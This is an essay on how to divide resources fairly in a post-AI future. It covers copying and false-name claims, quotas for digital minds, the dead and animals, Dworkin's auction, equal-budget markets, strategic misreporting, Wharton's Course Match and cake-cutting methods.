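Living people may also want to share. In a reply, jacob_cannell predicts that most attempts to align AI with humanity would not let people live forever off their original wealth, because most people want a society that taxes such wealth and gives some of it to new citizens. Voluntary donations, which the defender could suggest instead, might not achieve this. A person might gladly give up a tenth of their quota if everybody did, but see no point in doing it alone. If most people feel this way, donations will fail even though a tax would have wide support.

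A tax would not provide for newcomers indefinitely. If the system kept back 10% of all resources and divided the rest equally among 8.2 billion people, the reserve could provide quotas of the same size for about 910 million more. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, it would run out in seven years. The system could release the reserve more slowly, as a 2026 plan for handing out galaxies does with some of its shares, but no finite supply can give a fixed quota to an unlimited number of people.

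### The arithmetic of copying

Copying makes this problem much worse because it is so fast. Suppose ten people each hold a tenth of all computing power, and one of them, Mara, makes 90 copies of herself. Mara and her copies now make up 91 of 100 people. The system could give every copy its own quota, or it could have Mara and her copies share one.

| | Mara's line | Each member of the line | Each of the other nine |
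|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Every copy counts | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| One quota per line | 10% | 0.11% | 10% |

If one of n people makes m copies of themselves and every copy gets an equal quota, that person and the copies together hold (m + 1)/(n + m) of the total compute. This share approaches 100% as m grows.

If every copy gets an equal share, Mara can copy herself and reduce the other nine people's shares to a tenth of what they were, without asking them. Her own share also falls, from 10% to 1%, so if she cares only about how much compute she can use, copying benefits her only if her copies give her their shares. But if she wants as many people like herself as possible, copying serves that goal even when the copies keep everything.

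With one quota per line, the other nine people keep their full quotas, but each copy has only about a thousandth of the total, a ninety-first of what each of the other nine has. The best defence of this is that every copy remembers being Mara and deciding to make copies, so none of them can complain that somebody else made the decision. The copies might not be poor, either. If each original quota were an equal share of the reachable universe, and each share contained some 240 billion stars, each of the 91 would still have about 2.6 billion.

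That defence weakens with time. After a thousand years in separate worlds, the copies might have little in common, and it would be odd to tell one of them that she has a small quota because of a choice she barely remembers. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the original. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they suggest that closely related AI instances may share rights and responsibilities, and point out that we already hold people responsible for what they did at an earlier age.

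People could also exploit the difference between copies and children. If a child receives a new quota and a copy does not, Mara has a reason to alter each copy just enough to pass as a child. The system would need a threshold for how much alteration makes a new person, and people would then alter their copies to meet it.

### Claimants under false names

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which one participant pretends to be several. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) call a mechanism false-name-proof if each participant does best by reporting their wishes truthfully under a single name, whatever anyone else does. This is stronger than strategy-proofness, which only rules out gains from lying under one name.

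One of their examples uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which gives the goods to the people who value them most and charges each winner the value that others lose because that winner took part. Suppose two blocks of computing time are for sale. Mara values each block at 7, and Jonas values the pair at 12 but a single block at nothing. If Mara bids under her own name, she wins both blocks and pays 12, the value Jonas loses. If she poses as two people who each want one block, each identity wins a block and pays 5. This is because if one identity were absent, Jonas would win the pair, worth 12 to him, but with both present, the other identity gets a block worth 7, and the difference is 5. Mara pays 10 in total and saves 2.

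They proved that no auction of this general kind, in which people may bid on combinations of goods, can be both false-name-proof and Pareto efficient. The proof compares three situations, in all of which Jonas values the pair at 12 and a single block at nothing:

1. Two different people each value one block at 10. An efficient auction gives each of them a block. It would do the same if one of them valued their block at only slightly more than 2, and it could not charge that person more than the block was worth to them. Anyone who values a block at 10 could pretend to be that person, so each winner pays at most slightly more than 2.
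2. Mara values each block at 10. She could pose as the two people in the first situation, so the auction must not charge her more than slightly over 4 for both blocks.
3. Mara values each block at 5. Jonas should now win, because 12 is more than 10. But if Mara claims to value each block at 10, she gets both for slightly over 4 and gains almost 6. Lying pays, so the auction is not false-name-proof after all.

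The problem also arises when a system hands out shares without an auction. Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting*, proved that no proportional division can be false-name-proof. If two people have the same tastes, a proportional rule must give each of them half. If one of them adds a fake third person with those tastes, the rule must give each name a third, so the cheat gets two-thirds.

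Tsuruta and colleagues also found a rule that does stop people from gaining by using false names, but it wastes much of the resource when many people want the same part. If n people want the same part, each receives 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of it. Two people get half each. Three people get a quarter each, and the last quarter goes to waste. Each extra name halves the share that every name receives, so two names together get no more than one would have had. But the total handed out is only n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 2% for ten people and practically nothing for 100. They proved that no rule that is both envy-free and false-name-proof can guarantee to hand out more.

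Serving people in the order they logged in would stop people from using false names without wasting anything. But it would not be envy-free, because the first person could take everything they wanted.

Equal division works much better if each participant can collect under only one name. With that restriction, Tsuruta and colleagues found a rule for people with simple tastes that is proportional, envy-free and Pareto efficient, and that prevents anyone from increasing what they collect under one name by adding others. Tsuruta and colleagues think the restriction is realistic for something like time on a shared computer, since the operator can check who turns up.

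The restriction is harder to apply to copies, because Mara's copies really exist and could all turn up. A copy is a new person with her own claim if she spends her quota on her own life, but she is acting as a false name if she gives it to Mara. The system could ban such gifts, but then friends could not combine their quotas to live together, which Roko's ELYSIUM proposal allowed. A narrower rule would share out the quota of any copy who stops running among all claimants. This would defeat the trick of making a million copies and archiving them, though loyal copies could still keep running on little computing power and give away most of what they received.

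### Children and people created in private worlds

Parents can have children without meaning to gain resources, and a fair system should not treat all newcomers as frauds. But if each newcomer has a claim on everyone else, a few people can use up what the rest depend on by creating many newcomers. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income. If digital minds can reproduce quickly and are as entitled to the income as humans, an equal payment will eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. Spending the money where it does the most good would not help humans much either, because the money that keeps one human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

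They suggest judging restrictions on digital minds by asking whether we would accept the same restrictions on humans with the same abilities. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit how many they had. Parents might have to put up a bond that covered each child's needs, or the state might issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves exactly, a person might also have to share one vote with their duplicates.

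A bond would work well for people created inside private worlds. Before creating each inhabitant, the owner would have to permanently set aside enough compute for them. This gives inhabitants a claim to that compute, so the owner can't switch them off to save energy. It also avoids shrinking everyone else's quota, which would happen if every inhabitant became a claimant.

The size of the bond would determine how many people a given share of power could support. If every new person needed a gigawatt, the amount used earlier to illustrate a lavish private world, a nine-billionth of the Sun's output could support about 43 million people. At today's average of 2.3 kilowatts, it could support about 18 trillion. The inhabitants would have secure lives at either level, but at the lower one they would have almost nothing left for children of their own.

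A utopian story by Tamsin Leake, co-founder of the AI research group Orthogonal, allows copies of existing people but no children. In comments on another of her stories, *everything is okay*, Leake summarised the rule as "no kids allowed" and said the ethics of children were too hard to work out. A reader objected that the ruling AI would presumably be forcing many people who badly wanted families to go without.

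Leake suggested some unusual ways around this. Two parents could merge copies of their minds, and the merged mind could agree in advance to become childlike. Or a mind with no moral standing could control the child's body until a certain age, when the merged mind would take over. She also acknowledged that a more capable AI might find a way to permit ordinary children.

Allowing only copies, and no new children, makes some sense as a way to ensure consent, because an adult can decide beforehand whether to be copied and nobody can ask a child whether it wants to exist. But it protects other people's quotas poorly, because a copy can be made as soon as hardware is available, while an ordinary child takes nine months. The rule would therefore need to be combined with a limit of one quota per line of copies, or a similar rule.

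Even with well-designed limits, a quota for each person assumes that the system can count people. If minds can merge, split and run in many places at once, there may be no correct number. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a response to Bostrom and Shulman's later paper, criticizes their list of propositions as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if it were updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world in which the declaration's basic concepts no longer apply.

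### AI systems, animals and the dead

AI systems are especially hard to count, since one model can run as thousands of instances, and whoever owns the hardware decides how many. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems with moral status may deserve compensation for the benefits they provide and for the safety restrictions humans place on them. Developers could save copies of early systems and compensate them once it was safe. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued for paying AI systems for their work and creating institutions through which humans could make credible contracts with them.

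Paying AI systems wages avoids having to decide how many AI claimants there are, but it might not give them much of a share. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people keep making digital workers as long as it is profitable, wages could fall until they barely cover the cost of running one. An AI system that anyone can copy would have little power to bargain for more.

Animals have no bargaining power, so their treatment would depend on what the humans in charge cared about. An equal quota would suit them badly, since a hen has no use for the computing power of two galaxies. It would make more sense to guarantee each animal good living conditions and appoint someone to enforce the guarantee.

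The dead might have claims too, since the living can carry out their wishes or try to recreate them. Bostrom and Shulman think it possible that past generations should count equally with the living, and very plausible that they should receive at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. The dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one, so counting them equally would leave living people with less than a tenth of the total.

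Fixing each group's share before anyone can multiply is one way to avoid an endless dispute over numbers. Bostrom and Shulman give several possible minimums for humans. The most modest is that everyone should have access to at least a fantastically good life. A more demanding one would give each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, or about 2 million stars, provided no extraterrestrials had a claim to it. Together, these shares would use less than a thousandth of 1% of all resources. The most ambitious minimum would leave a significant fraction, such as 10%, under the control of people alive at the time.

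Both papers also discuss giving 0.01% of resources to humans and the rest to digital minds that gain unusually much from them. A utilitarian would find this 99.99% as good as giving those minds everything, and most humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because each person would still have about 24 million stars. A division like this would protect humans however many digital minds there were, but the digital minds would still have to decide how to handle copying among themselves.

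*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the original paper conflates minds that each benefit more than a human with minds that are merely more numerous. Fixed group shares directly address growing numbers, but a mind that benefits more from each unit of energy might have a claim to a larger quota even if it never made a copy.

The estimate of 90% also depends on what people want. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on futures in which humans keep only a tiny share of the universe, argues that such a share would eventually limit how long people could live, because resources will run short after the stars burn out. At the same rate of use, a ten-thousandth of the energy lasts a ten-thousandth as long. This would hardly matter to someone who wanted a comfortable life of a billion years, but a person who hoped to live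 as long as physics allows would lose almost all of that time.

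## Dworkin's island auction and equal-budget markets

An equal quota of every resource gives people things they hardly use. Someone whose private world needs fast processors but little storage would want to trade storage for processors, and someone else would probably welcome that trade. In *What Is Equality?*, a two-part article from 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described an auction that lets people choose their own mix of resources while keeping their shares equal.

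### Bidding with clamshells

In Dworkin's thought experiment, shipwrecked people reach an uninhabited island that is rich in resources, and they expect to stay for many years. They agree that nobody has a prior right to anything on it and that they should divide it equally. An equal division must pass Dworkin's "envy test", which requires that nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. The *Editors' Note* to a later essay on Dworkin traces this idea to the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian.

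Passing the envy test is not enough to make a division fair. Suppose the person in charge traded everything on the island for plovers' eggs and old claret, then gave everyone identical portions. Nobody would envy anyone else's share, but a survivor who disliked both could fairly object that a different stock of goods would have suited them much better.

Dworkin therefore gives everyone the same number of clamshells, which are worthless except as money for the auction. The auctioneer proposes a price for each item and adjusts the prices until every item has exactly one buyer. Anyone may ask to have an item split, so that they can bid for part of a field. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes the auction as continuing until the market clears in this way and nobody wants to run it again. Nobody then has grounds to envy another person's bundle, because they could have bought it with their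 own clamshells.

The price of an item reflects how much other people want it. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of course notes, explains that people with popular tastes can therefore buy less than people with unusual ones. Someone who wanted computing power close to Earth, as billions of others did, would get fewer units than someone content with a remote galaxy. A 2026 plan for handing out galaxies also uses auctions. Luck still plays some part. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2019) points out that an auction can clear at several sets of prices, and a bidder might do better under one than another.

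People's holdings will become unequal after the auction. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of Dworkin's book of that name, notes that some islanders will work harder than others and become richer. If the islanders are equally talented, Dworkin sees no loss of equality, since the poorer ones chose leisure. By the same reasoning, a person who used their whole quota on one spectacular century could not fairly complain that a thriftier neighbour was still running a world a million years later.

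### Why the result is fair and efficient

In *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, Varian (1974) called a division fair if it is both envy-free and Pareto efficient. An equal-budget market achieves both. Everyone receives the same number of tokens and faces the same prices. Each person buys their favorite bundle among those they can afford, taking the cheapest if several are equally good. Prices are set so that demand equals supply, except that anything left over has a price of zero.

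Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, for the same reason as on the island. Each bundle costs no more than the common budget, so anyone who preferred another person's would have bought it.

The result is efficient, meaning that no other division would make one person better off and nobody worse off. In such a division, the person who gained would need a bundle they could not afford, since otherwise they would have bought it. Everyone else would need a bundle costing at least what they spent, since otherwise they would have bought the cheaper one. The new bundles would therefore cost more in total than people spent, which is impossible because their spending already equals the price of everything there is.

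The market also satisfies the sharing incentive. A 1/n slice of every resource costs 1/n of what people spend in total, which is never more than one person's budget. Everyone can therefore afford that slice, so they buy either it or something they like at least as much.

Idle quotas are no longer a problem either. Suppose two people share 100 units of energy and one of them has no use for more than 10. That person leaves most of their tokens unspent, the price falls, and the other person buys the remaining 90 units.

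These proofs assume that people care only about their own bundles, so they don't apply to Noor and Viktor, who each cared more about whether the other had a temple.

### Finding the prices

An AI system would not have to hold an auction if it knew what everyone wanted. For resources that it can divide as finely as it likes, it could calculate the outcome with a method that Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published in 1959. The Eisenberg–Gale programme chooses the division that maximises

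ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₙ

where u₁ is the value of the first person's bundle to that person, and so on. The only constraint is that the system cannot hand out more of a resource than exists. In the basic version, a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its units.

The logarithm makes equal proportional gains count equally. Going from 100 points to 200 adds as much to the sum as going from 1,000 to 2,000. It also makes the units of measurement irrelevant, because multiplying all of one person's points by a thousand adds a constant to the sum and does not change which division is best.

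The same calculation gives the prices. For each resource, the system works out how much the maximum would rise if there were one more unit, and *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* (2016) shows that this amount is the market price. Under the conditions for a maximum, which *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) sets out, each person's bundle contains only the resources that give them the most value per token, which is what a sensible shopper would buy at those prices.

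Take 100 units of processing and 100 units of storage. Ann values processing at 3 points a unit and storage at 1. Ben values both at 1. Each has 100 tokens.

Both prices are one token per unit. Ann gets 3 points per token from processing and 1 from storage, so she spends all her tokens on processing. Ben gets 1 point per token from either, so he is willing to take the storage. The logarithms give the same prices. Another unit of processing would raise Ann's 300 points by 1%, and another unit of storage would raise Ben's 100 points by 1%, so an extra unit of either resource is equally valuable.

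| Division | Ann's points | Ben's points | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of both resources | 200 | 100 | 300 | 20,000 |
| Equal-budget market | 300 | 100 | 400 | 30,000 |
| Raise the lowest score as far as possible | 150 | 150 | 300 | 22,500 |
| Everything to Ann | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the product, which is highest in the market outcome. Compared with an even split, Ann gains 100 points and Ben gains nothing. He might feel that he deserved some of the gain, since Ann could not have had all the processing unless he gave up his half. But he has no reason to envy her, because her bundle is also worth 100 to him.

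The other two divisions show what can go wrong with simpler aims. Giving everything to Ann achieves the same total as the market but leaves Ben with nothing. Raising the lowest score as far as possible gives Ben all the storage and half the processing. Ann values his bundle at 250 and her own at 150, so she envies Ben. *Stochastic Online Fisher Markets* (2022) describes the logarithmic rule as a compromise between these utilitarian and egalitarian aims, and notes that it guarantees both efficiency and freedom from envy.

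The rule also works well with a quota that people share with their copies. *Matching Markets* (2021) lists "buyer-splitting invariance" among the rule's properties. This means that if a buyer splits into two with the same tastes and they divide the budget, together they can still buy what the original would have bought. If each line were limited to one budget, Mara would gain nothing from copying herself.

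### Expensive tastes

Equal budgets can leave people with very unequal lives. Suppose Lena and Oscar share 100 units of computing power. Lena wants a fishing village and gets 9 points of welfare from each unit. Oscar wants warring empires, simulated in every detail, and gets 1 point from each.

| Aim | Lena's units | Oscar's units | Lena's welfare | Oscar's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | 50 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
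| Equal welfare | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Highest total welfare | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Under equality of welfare, as Dworkin defines it, the system moves resources between people "until no further transfer would leave them more equal in welfare" (quoted in Arneson, *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*). Dworkin rejected this aim because of expensive tastes. In his example, Louis has as much welfare as everyone else, then deliberately acquires a taste for luxuries. His old pleasures no longer satisfy him, so equality of welfare requires everyone else to give him more. Dworkin thought that people should consider what others would have to give up when deciding what to aim for, and prices show them that.

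A person with a disability, though, may need more resources to do the same things, and this is not a matter of taste. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) sums up Dworkin's aim as making shares "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", so that people bear the consequences of their choices but not of bad luck in their bodies and talents. To do this, Dworkin asked how much insurance people would have bought with equal budgets if they had known how common each misfortune was but not whether they would suffer it.

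Insurance of this kind could apply to private worlds. If one person in a thousand had a mind that took ten units of computing power to run, and everyone else's took one, each person would have to contribute about 0.009 units for full cover, which nearly everyone would accept. Someone whose mind took a billion units would probably get only part of what they needed, because few people would give up such a large premium to insure against something so unlikely.

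The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in 1989 that Dworkin was wrong about which disadvantages justice should compensate. In one of his examples, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, while Paul loves photography, which is expensive, and cannot help hating fishing. Cohen thought that Paul had suffered bad luck, just as a person with a disability has, and that justice should give people equal access to advantage, a broad notion covering both welfare and resources. Paul would have a claim to help, but Louis, who deliberately cultivated his expensive tastes, would not. Arneson had proposed a similar view, equal opportunity for welfare, under which people should start with equally good prospects and then live with the results of their choices.

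Dworkin replied that people do not usually regard their own convictions about what is worth doing as misfortunes. Oscar, for example, would not see his love of warring empires as a handicap. Dworkin made an exception for cravings that people wish they did not have, which insurance could cover.

This dispute would change if people could edit their own minds. Cohen held people responsible for tastes they could have avoided or could now unlearn. If Oscar refused the system's offer of a painless way to become as easy to please as Lena, his taste would look much more like Louis's. Most expensive tastes would become choices, and Cohen's rule would come close to Dworkin's. The main exception would be people who could not remove a taste without losing something central to who they were, and it would be hard to say how central it had to be.

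Newly created minds are a harder case because they didn't choose their tastes. Under Cohen's rule, the owner of a private world could create a thousand people who would each be miserable with less than a galaxy, and all of them would have a claim on everyone else. A bond requiring creators to provide for the minds they make would handle this better than a rule about tastes.

### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

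In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined the opposite of Oscar, a "utility monster" that gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. A utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. If Lena got 9,000 points from each unit instead of 9, the system that maximised total welfare would still give her all 100 units. Equal welfare would give her about a hundredth of one unit, and equal budgets would still give her 50.

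Shulman and Bostrom think such beings could exist. They call them "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human and so live through thousands of years of experience in one year. It might also feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pain, since its designer would not have to keep the imbalance between pain and pleasure that evolution gave us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution had more reason to give us severe pain than great pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, whereas no single meal matters as much.

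A designer could also make minds that were very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and one that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. If welfare consists in getting what you want, these minds would be as well off as possible with almost no resources. In an equal-budget market they would leave their tokens unspent, so other people would get more.

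It is harder to compare how strongly different people want things. A person's choices show how much they want each thing relative to the others, but they would make the same choices if all their points were doubled. So choices can't show that Lena's 9 points reflect a preference nine times as strong as Oscar's 1. Equal budgets avoid this problem because they don't require comparing one person's welfare with another's.

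Shulman and Bostrom also criticise methods that give every set of preferences an equal say, because a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind. Equal budgets face the same objection if anything with preferences receives one, so someone still has to decide first who gets tokens.

A more serious objection is that equal budgets ignore how much good each person could do with extra resources. If Lena could turn one more unit into a thousand years of joy, and Oscar would use it to render the buttons on his soldiers' uniforms, equality seems a poor reason to leave it with him. But ignoring such differences also prevents people from getting a larger budget by making themselves, or the minds they create, more efficient at enjoying things. That protection seems worth having for resources people already hold by right.

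### How people can gain by lying

The calculation for Ann and Ben assumed that both told the truth. Ben can do better by claiming to value processing at 2 points a unit. The price of processing then rises to 4/3 of a token and the price of storage falls to 2/3. Ann can afford only 75 units of processing, and Ben gets the other 25 and all the storage. He now has 125 points by his true values, up from 100, and Ann has dropped from 300 to 225.

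He does best by claiming to value processing at just under 3, which brings him about 133 points and leaves Ann with 200. He cannot push her below 200, because an honest person can always buy an even share of both resources.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that when two people trade two goods, no rule can be strategy-proof, be Pareto efficient, and leave each person at least as well off as they started. If both start with an equal share, the last condition is the sharing incentive.

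Ann and Ben are enough to show why. Suppose there were a rule with all three properties.

1. Ben claims to value processing at 2. By that claim an even share is worth 150 points, and all the storage is worth only 100, so he must get some processing. Ann must then have no storage, or the two could gain by trading it for processing. So Ben gets all the storage and at least 25 units of processing, truly worth 125 points to him. If lying is not to pay, honesty must also bring him at least 125 points, and by the same argument about trade this means at least 25 units of processing.
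2. Ann claims to value processing at 1.25 while Ben is honest. Ben must get at least 100 points, which an efficient rule can give him only if he has all the storage. Ann's even share is worth 112.5 points by her claim, so she must get at least 90 units of processing. If lying is not to pay, honesty must also bring her at least 270 points, which leaves Ben at most 10 units of processing.

When both are honest, Ben would have to get at least 25 units and at most 10, so no such rule exists.

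Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that, with two people, any rule that is both strategy-proof and efficient lets one of them dictate the outcome. In 2002, Shigehiro Serizawa extended Hurwicz's result to any number of people.

### Why lying matters less in a crowd

Ben gained by moving the prices, and a single person in a large market can hardly move them at all. Suppose the market has equal numbers of people like Ann and people like Ben, with 100 units of each resource for every pair. If only one Ben lies, and he chooses the best possible exaggeration, his true points are as follows:

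| People in the market | Honest | Best lie |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 108.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 101.3 |
| 200 | 100 | 100.1 |

With 8.2 billion people, the gain would be about three billionths of a point. A clumsy lie would lose Ben points. Among 20 people, if he claimed to value processing at 2, the system would spend all his tokens on processing at a price of 1.1, leaving him with 91 points.

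Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turned this observation into a standard for judging mechanisms. A mechanism meets the standard if honesty is the best policy for someone who treats prices as fixed, and comes arbitrarily close to the best policy as the market grows. Equal-budget markets meet this standard but fail the stricter one that Hurwicz used.

A large market doesn't protect against lying if people lie together. If all the Bens had AI representatives running the same software, and all of them claimed to value processing at 2, each Ben would get 125 points, as he does in the market of two. A large market also doesn't help when only a few people want the same thing, such as a particular galaxy.

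Equality of welfare is much easier to exploit. A person who successfully understates by half the welfare they get from each unit of computing power will receive nearly twice as many units, even among billions of claimants.

### If the system can read preferences

A system that could read people's preferences directly would not need their reports, so Hurwicz's theorem would no longer constrain it. Rules based on welfare would benefit most, since they depend most on information that people have reason to distort, while a large market would benefit less.

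People could still change what they want. Ben could ask to have his mind altered so that he really valued processing at 2, and he would then get the extra 25 units even if his mind were read accurately. In a large market, he would gain as little from this as from lying. Under equal welfare, a person who became half as easy to please would get nearly twice the resources, though they would be no happier. Someone whose real aim was to control matter and energy might accept the change.

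Reading preferences would also help people who have trouble stating them. Budish and Kessler (2017), in *Can Agents 'Report Their Types'?*, ran an experiment in which people choosing university courses reported their real preferences instead of ones the experimenters had assigned. They did so "accurately enough" for a near-equal-budget market to make the results fairer and more efficient, but their mistakes still did noticeable harm. Most of us would find it much harder to put numbers on features of a private world we had never lived in than on university courses.

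The drawback is that claimants would have to trust the system. An islander can count the clamshells and check the prices, but a person who is told that they do not really want more storage cannot easily show that the system is wrong.

### Course Match at Wharton

Because of the experiment, the Wharton School, a business school in Philadelphia, began using the mechanism in 2013 to assign students to courses. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked for about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a semester.

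Course seats cannot be split, so a market with exactly equal budgets can be impossible. If two students each have 5,000 tokens and want the last seat on a course, both can afford it at any price up to 5,000, and neither can above that. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (2023) explains that Eric Budish solved this by making budgets slightly unequal and accepting small mismatches between supply and demand. At Wharton, each second-year student had 5,000 tokens plus a random extra of up to 80. First-year students had smaller budgets, so budgets were nearly equal only within each year group.

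Students rated each course from 0 to 100. They could add or subtract up to 200 points for a pair of courses that went especially well or badly together, and the website showed them which timetables their ratings implied they would like best. The software then did the shopping:

1. It searched for prices at which demand roughly matched the number of seats. In the run for spring 2014, seven servers spent 48 hours trying 2 million sets of prices, which meant solving 4.5 billion small problems about which timetable a student would choose.
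2. It raised the prices of overfull courses until nobody was assigned to a seat that did not exist.
3. It offered students up to 10% more tokens, which they could use only for seats that were still empty. Second-year students went before first-years, and within each year those with the smallest random extras went first.

The theory guarantees that the market errors left after the initial search need be no worse than every course being about two seats over or under capacity. The software did much better than that in the spring 2014 run, where the best result left 13 seats empty in courses with a positive price. The theory also guarantees that if one student envies another with a nearly equal budget, removing a single course from the other's timetable would end the envy.

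Wharton had previously used an auction in which students placed their own bids with artificial money. That system rewarded guesswork. A student who expected a favourite course to be free would bid low and save tokens for others, but could lose the seat if the guess was wrong. Course Match buys on a student's behalf once the prices are known, so the student has no need to guess. Budish and colleagues compared its first year with the auction's last:

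| | Auction | Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, fall | 32% | 13% |
| Second-years with none of the 20 most expensive courses, spring | 54% | 32% |
| Inequality in the value of second-years' timetables, fall | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Inequality in the value of second-years' timetables, spring | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Students who agreed that the allocation was fair | 28% | 65% |
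| Students satisfied with their timetable | 45% | 64% |
| Students who rated the registration system as effective | 24% | 53% |

The inequality figures are Gini coefficients, which are 0 if everyone's timetable has the same total price and 1 if one student holds everything. They are an imperfect measure, because a student who loves unpopular courses may be delighted with a timetable whose total price is zero. Budish and colleagues could not compare envy directly, because bids in the old auction did not show what students really wanted.

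The surveys covered different groups of students in different years, and some of the improvement may reflect how unpopular the auction had become by the end. In 2010, 43% of students had rated the registration system as effective, so the rise to 53% is smaller when measured from that year. But perceived fairness rose sharply, and popular courses were spread more fairly in both semesters.

*Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (2024) reports that several business schools have replaced bidding with mechanisms of this kind. The 2023 work on practical algorithms also tested the theory's claim about honesty on real students' preferences, and found that students could sometimes gain from simple lies even though the mechanism met Azevedo and Budish's standard. A market of 1,700 students can evidently be too small to rely on a result about very large markets, especially when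 a popular course has only a few seats. The same work proposed a modified mechanism that made profitable lies much rarer, and a much faster algorithm that filled real courses with no market error.

The amount of calculation depends heavily on whether the goods can be split. University courses can't be, and no known method is fast for every possible set of preferences over them. Budish and colleagues estimated that Ohio State University, with about 60,000 students, would need some 20 times as much computing time as Wharton to allocate courses. Processing and storage come in units small enough to treat as divisible, so if each person values a bundle at the sum of the values of its parts, a system could use the Eisenberg–Gale programme instead of searching for prices.

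## Cake-cutting: dividing a resource whose parts people value differently

The market calculation for processing and storage assumes that all units of a resource are interchangeable. But people value different times and places differently. Someone who wants to exchange messages with friends will prefer computing time in the next thousand years and a place near Earth. A hermit might prefer a remote region, and a patient person might prefer a later date, when the same energy may support more computation.

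Mathematicians call the problem of dividing a resource whose parts people value differently cake-cutting. The cake is a line from 0 to 1. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) points out that this line can stand for time on a shared facility or a tract of land. Each person has a valuation, which gives every piece of the line a number of points. The standard model assumes that separate pieces are together worth the sum of their values, and that a piece's value changes smoothly as its edge moves. Unless a rule forbids it, one person's share can be many separate pieces.

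These assumptions don't always hold for private worlds. If a simulation has to run without interruption, ten separate years are worth less than ten consecutive ones. The model also assumes that a piece is worth the same to Ada whoever holds the rest, so it can represent a wish to live near the Andromeda galaxy but not a wish to live near Bram, because Bram's location depends on the division.

If the system doesn't know people's valuations, it has to ask. The standard model, named after Jack Robertson and William Webb, allows two kinds of question, or query:

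- An evaluation query asks a person how many points a given stretch is worth to them.
- A cut query gives a person a starting point and a number of points, and asks where a stretch worth that much would end.

A method's efficiency is measured by the number of queries it needs in the worst case. Calculations with the answers don't count, as Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) explain in *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries*.

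### Cut-and-choose

Two people can divide a resource by having one cut it into two shares and the other choose a share. Suppose Ada and Bram are dividing 100 years of a computer's time, and each has 100 points to spread over the years according to how much they value them. Ada gives every year 1 point. Bram is in a hurry, so he gives each of the first 20 years 4 points and each later year a quarter of a point.

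Ada cuts the century at year 50, into two halves that she values at 50 points each. Bram values the first half at 87.5 points and the second at 12.5, so he takes the first and Ada gets the second. Neither envies the other, because Ada values the halves equally and Bram chose the one he prefers. According to *An Improved Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (2018), this takes only two queries.

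### Proportional shares for billions of people

With more people, proportional shares are much easier to guarantee than envy-free ones. In the 1940s, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster found a method in which each of n people marks the point where a piece starting at the left end would be worth 1/n of the cake to them. The person with the leftmost mark takes the piece up to that mark and leaves, and the others repeat the process with what remains. The others lose nothing, because each of them thinks the departing person took at most 1/n of the cake. For 8.2 billion people, this would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ marks.

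Shimon Even and Azaria Paz found a much quicker method in 1984. When the number of people is a power of two, it works like this:

1. Everyone marks the point that splits the cake into two parts of equal value to them.
2. The system puts the marks in order and cuts at the last mark of the left half of the group.
3. The people in the left half of the order share the left part of the cake, and the others share the right part.
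4. Each group repeats the process with its own part until everyone is alone with a piece.

Suppose Cleo and Dev join Ada and Bram. Bram's mark is at year 12.5, Cleo's at year 40, Ada's at year 50 and Dev's at year 70. The system cuts at year 40, so Bram and Cleo share the first 40 years and Ada and Dev share the last 60. Everyone values their group's part at 50 points or more. The next round gives each person at least half of that value, so all four end up with at least 25 points. Ada, for example, marks year 70 as the middle of the last 60 years. If Dev's mark is later, Ada gets years 40 to 70, worth 30 points to her.

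If the group has an odd number of people, they mark a different fraction. Five people would mark two-fifths of the value, and the system would split them into groups of two and three.

Each round halves the size of the groups, so 8.2 billion people need about 33 rounds. Each person makes one mark per round, for a total of about 2.7 × 10¹¹ marks. People can mark at the same time within a round, so if each round took a minute, everyone could finish in about half an hour.

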